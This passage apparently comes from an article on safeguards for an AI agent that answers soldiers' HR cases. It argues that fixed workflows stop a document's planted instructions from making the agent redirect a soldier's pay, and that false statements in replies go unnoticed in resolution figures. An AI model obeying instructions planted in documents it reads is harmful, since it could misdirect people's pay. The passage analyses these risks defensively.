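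Fixed workflows are probably the strongest of the three safeguards because they work even when the model's interpretation is entirely wrong. An agent that has no action for changing a bank account can't redirect a soldier's pay, whatever instructions a document contains. Fixed workflows do little to prevent false statements in ordinary replies, which are also the mistakes least likely to show up in Salesforce's resolution figures.

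A reply is also hard to reverse. HRC can reopen a case or move it to another office, but it can't take back advice a soldier has already followed. If it kept complete transcripts, though, it could search them after discovering an outdated rule and write to everyone who had received the wrong answer.
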